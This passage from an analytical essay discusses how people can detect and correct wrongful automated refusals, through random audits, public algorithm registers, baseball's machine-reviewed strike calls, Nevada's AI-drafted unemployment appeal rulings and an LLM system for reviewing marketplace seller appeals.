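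Second reviewers often overturned rejections because they had checked more, not because they had reasoned better. They might, for example, look up a supplier in an outside database or verify an invoice. On average, overturned cases involved 144% more such checks than cases where the rejection stood. The study wasn't designed to show that the extra checks caused the reversals, and reviewers may have looked harder at cases that already seemed doubtful. But a reviewer probably couldn't have cleared a seller of using fake invoices without checking the invoices.

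To get the same result, a benefits agency would have to let its reviewers phone an employer or search a registry, and give them enough time to do it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes guaranteed access for reviewers and published timelines for their work. Alfrink and colleagues' review includes the simpler suggestion of letting people talk directly to the decision-maker. Aisha's bank could have learned about the debts in a five-minute conversation.

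### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

Better appeals still don't reach people who never appeal. An agency can find some of them with a random audit. Suppose that it refused 10,000 people last year who didn't appeal. It picks 400 of them at random and asks experienced caseworkers to decide each application again without seeing the first result. The caseworkers conclude that 60 of the 400 qualified, an error rate of 15%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

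1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The true rate is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%, or roughly 1,150 to 1,850 people.

Hiding the first result guards against automation bias, but it won't work if the caseworkers know that every file is a refusal. The agency should mix in some approved applications, which would also show how often it approves people by mistake.

Unlike appeals, the audit covers people who didn't understand the letter, were too ill to respond or assumed the computer was right. It also identifies 60 people whom the agency can now pay. About 1,440 others remain unidentified, but their files may share a fault with the 60. For example, if the program had counted child benefit twice in 25 of the 60 cases, the agency could search the remaining 9,600 files for the same error.

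The margin of error covers only random variation in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for mistakes by the caseworkers, who may miss the same things the system does. If the agency's record wrongly lists a man as owning a car, they will refuse him again. To find such errors, the agency has to collect new evidence about some of the people whose refusals the caseworkers upheld. If it visits 100 of those 340 people and finds that 10 qualify, that suggests about 34 more mistakes among the 340, which brings the total to 94 out of 400, or 23.5%. Because the agency visited only 100 people, the margin of error is now about 6 points.

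The Inspector General's 2022 review of Medicare Advantage refusals shows that auditing a random sample is practical, although its reviewers knew what the insurers had decided. Even a perfect audit would miss people who gave up on the application form, because they never received a decision that could be sampled. A bank could use an audit to check whether it had followed its own lending policy, but it would have to lend to some of the people it normally refuses to learn who would have repaid.

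### Registers and published figures

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that an agency uses. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. Claimants can learn from a register that software was involved, and journalists can learn what to request. But agencies write the entries themselves. Amsterdam's register listed equal treatment as an advantage of Smart Check, but the pilot later contradicted that claim.

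Registers would be more useful if agencies added random audit results and monthly counts, not just percentages, of refusals, appeals and reversals. Abiri also wants organisations to publish a log of changes to their rules, which readers could compare with those counts. If reversals doubled the month after an agency introduced version 5 of its rules, people refused that month would have a reason to reread their letters, and a reporter would know which files to request. This is a proposal, and its value depends on someone reading the figures.

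### Correcting everyone with the same fault

A tribunal usually decides one person's case, and robodebt continued for years after individuals had won. Abiri argues that a remedy should correct both the outcome and the rule. To correct the rule, someone has to ask after every successful appeal why the first decision was wrong. Sometimes the reason is particular to one person, such as a new job she forgot to mention. But if the fault is in the software or a shared database, the agency should look for other people it affected.

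Decision records make that search possible. In the earlier example from Telangana, the rickshaw puller's match with a car owner scored 82, just above the cut-off of 80. After correcting his case, the state could list every family that lost a card because of a vehicle match that scored between 80 and 85. It could restore those cards first and then check who owned the vehicles. Without stored scores, it would have to recheck all 1.9 million cancellations or wait for each family to find its own proof.

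Reversing a decision doesn't reliably teach the person who made it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied what baseball umpires did after a machine publicly overruled them. Umpires who had just learned that their strike zone was too small called a slightly larger one for the rest of the game. The researchers could no longer detect a difference by the start of the umpires' next game, although they couldn't rule out a small one. Software, by contrast, stays the same after a reversal until somebody changes it, but a good correction then lasts.

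### A human decision and a machine appeal

Major League Baseball also has an appeal that no person decides. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire judges whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge the call immediately by tapping their helmet. A camera system that tracks the ball then shows everyone where it went and confirms or reverses the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

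Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 challenges in baseball by 24 August, of which 53.6% succeeded. Because cameras track every pitch, baseball's records also show the mistakes that nobody challenged, unlike those of an insurer or a welfare agency. Batters whose team had a challenge left contested only about 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, while pitchers and catchers contested about 31% to 65%. These professionals had watched the pitch, knew the rule and needed only to tap a helmet, so a claimant with a confusing letter and a month to gather documents is likely to miss more mistakes.

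The challenger's position seems to matter too. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, up to mid-June, catchers won 59.4% of their challenges, batters 47.4% and pitchers 34.8%. Catchers may do better because they see the ball arrive, or because they choose their challenges more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that players' challenges were much more closely related to what they could observe than to the ball's exact position. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, publishes how many successful challenges each player could have made but didn't. A benefits agency could only estimate the equivalent number, using a random audit.

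The prospect of a challenge may also improve the first decision. Umpires in 2026 were much less likely than in earlier seasons to call a strike on a pitch outside the zone, but about as likely to call a ball on a pitch inside it. The league changed its definition of the zone in the same year, so the challenge system may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues also cite a tennis study by Almog and colleagues, in which automated review reduced officials' errors on close calls but made them more likely to call a ball in. Officials who expect a review may try to avoid the errors that embarrass them most, even if other errors do more harm.

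A machine can review ball and strike calls because the question is narrow and the cameras supply new evidence. The strike zone is defined as a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Earlier versions followed the rulebook's three-dimensional zone more closely, but players found the results unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the definition. A batter can challenge the umpire's call but not the definition of the zone. In a welfare appeal, people often most want to dispute the standard itself, and cameras can't show whether a claimant had a good reason to leave her job.

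### AI in Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada is using AI for that harder kind of question. When someone appeals an unemployment decision, an official called a referee hears both sides and normally writes a ruling within 30 days. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a tool run by Google will now read the material from the hearing, check the relevant law and draft the ruling, which the referee must sign before it takes effect.

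The case for the tool is reasonable. Appeals built up during the pandemic, and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) quotes the department's chief information officer saying that few people have the legal knowledge to hear them. A claimant who waits months for a correct ruling may lose her home in the meantime. The referee has also heard the witnesses, and so can check the draft against their testimony.

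The time savings are less certain. The tool takes about five minutes, and the department expects checking to add 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, a case takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest cases would therefore take longer with the tool, while a three-hour case would take much less time only if a referee can properly check three hours' work in half an hour. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a warning that the savings will appear only if the review is "very cursory".

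*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claims that the tool had already cut turnaround times by up to 75%. The Nevada Independent later reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch and that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals. The 75% figure therefore can't describe ordinary use. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents. The department's director says the department has fixed these problems.

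The contract requires state workers to judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. That would allow 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, and referees would have to catch them. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many they catch and how often referees get such cases wrong without the tool. The department could find out by having each referee record a decision and a short reason before opening the draft. It could then count how often the draft changed the referee's mind and check whether each change was an improvement.

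The state can use the tool without claimants' consent. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece, objects that claimants may not know about it and can't opt out. A claimant who suspects that a ruling ignored her evidence would want to know whether the referee or the software had summarised it, so it seems the state should at least notify claimants when the tool is used.

Claimants can also use AI, for instance by asking a chatbot to explain a refusal and draft an appeal. This could help people who write poorly or can't afford a lawyer, as long as the chatbot doesn't invent a law. But if appeals double and the number of referees stays the same, agencies will feel more pressure to automate the appeal rulings too.

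### Letting machines say yes

The online marketplace gives a better idea of what a machine could safely decide. Du and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, built a system that reads a rejected seller's appeal and recommends approval, rejection or a request for more information, such as an original invoice from the supplier. In an early test, a language model alone agreed with the human reviewers 70.8% of the time. Letting it ask for information raised agreement to 87.5%, and the full system, which also used past cases, reached 95.8%. These percentages correspond to 17, 21 and 23 matching decisions out of 24, so the test was apparently very small.

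In live use, the system matched the human reviewer in 132 of the 136 cases (97.1%), although the paper also gives a figure of 96.3%. Du and colleagues emphasise that it never approved a seller whom the human kept blocked, which protects the marketplace. For sellers, wrongful rejection matters more, and the published rates imply that the system rejected one of the 48 sellers whom the human reinstated. Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to information the system lacked, but in that one case it apparently rejected the seller outright instead of asking for more information.

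If the marketplace had allowed the system only to approve, 47 sellers could have had their accounts back without waiting for a person, and human reviewers would have had 89 cases left. WISeR, the Medicare programme, follows the same principle. The evidence is thin, because even with 47 correct approvals out of 47, the true error rate could still be about 6%, and the human reviewers whose decisions were used to judge accuracy may have been wrong.

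A machine could also recheck every refusal, including those nobody appealed, which would cost far too much with human reviewers. It would have to use different data from the first system, or at least fail in different ways. Because language models tend to share mistakes, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a refusal was right. Its disagreement is more useful, because it gives a person a reason to open the file. The final decision on a refusal should stay with someone who can hear an explanation nobody anticipated and check it.

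### Cost, delay, gaming and privacy

Good reviewers are expensive, and an organisation with thin profits may say it can't afford them. At an hour per file, however, the audit of 400 refusals would take 400 hours, while reviewing every refusal would take 10,000. Caputo adds that an agency can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight needn't grow as fast as the number of cases. If the organisation does nothing, the people it wrongly refused bear the harm.

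Extra checks can also slow decisions for everyone, including people with simple claims. Audits avoid this because they examine past decisions, and continued payment makes a slow appeal less harmful. A reviewer who asks for more documents does delay the decision, but the applicant could be allowed to choose between waiting for the documents to be considered and getting a decision on the existing file.

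Some organisations fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. The risk is real for facts that are easy to fake, such as keywords in a CV. It is much smaller when an applicant sees only her own record and the organisation verifies any correction. Aisha, for example, can't use her bank statement to prove a repayment she never made. Where secrecy is justified, a regulator or another trusted outsider can inspect the model instead.

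People might also file hopeless appeals, particularly if their payments continue during the appeal. Baseball deters this by giving each team a limited number of challenges and deducting one whenever a challenge fails. Lee and colleagues found that teams with one challenge left were only slightly more cautious than teams with two, so the limit may not hold back many good challenges. But a baseball team gets two new challenges the next day. A claimant who lost her right to appeal after one failed appeal could lose her income the next time the agency made a mistake. It would be fairer to turn away only repeat appeals that contain nothing new.

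Privacy is the hardest of the four to settle, because the record that proves a mistake may also contain someone's debts, illnesses and family details. An agency can publish its figures without names and leave out groups so small that readers could recognise a person. It can also restrict access to individual records and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed. But a pattern may take years to emerge. More than three years into Mobley's lawsuit, the two sides were still arguing about which applicants Workday's tools had scored. If employers had deleted everything after twelve months, many of those applicants could never find out that they had been scored. Giving each person a copy of her record with the decision would partly solve this, because she would still have the evidence after the organisation deleted its own.
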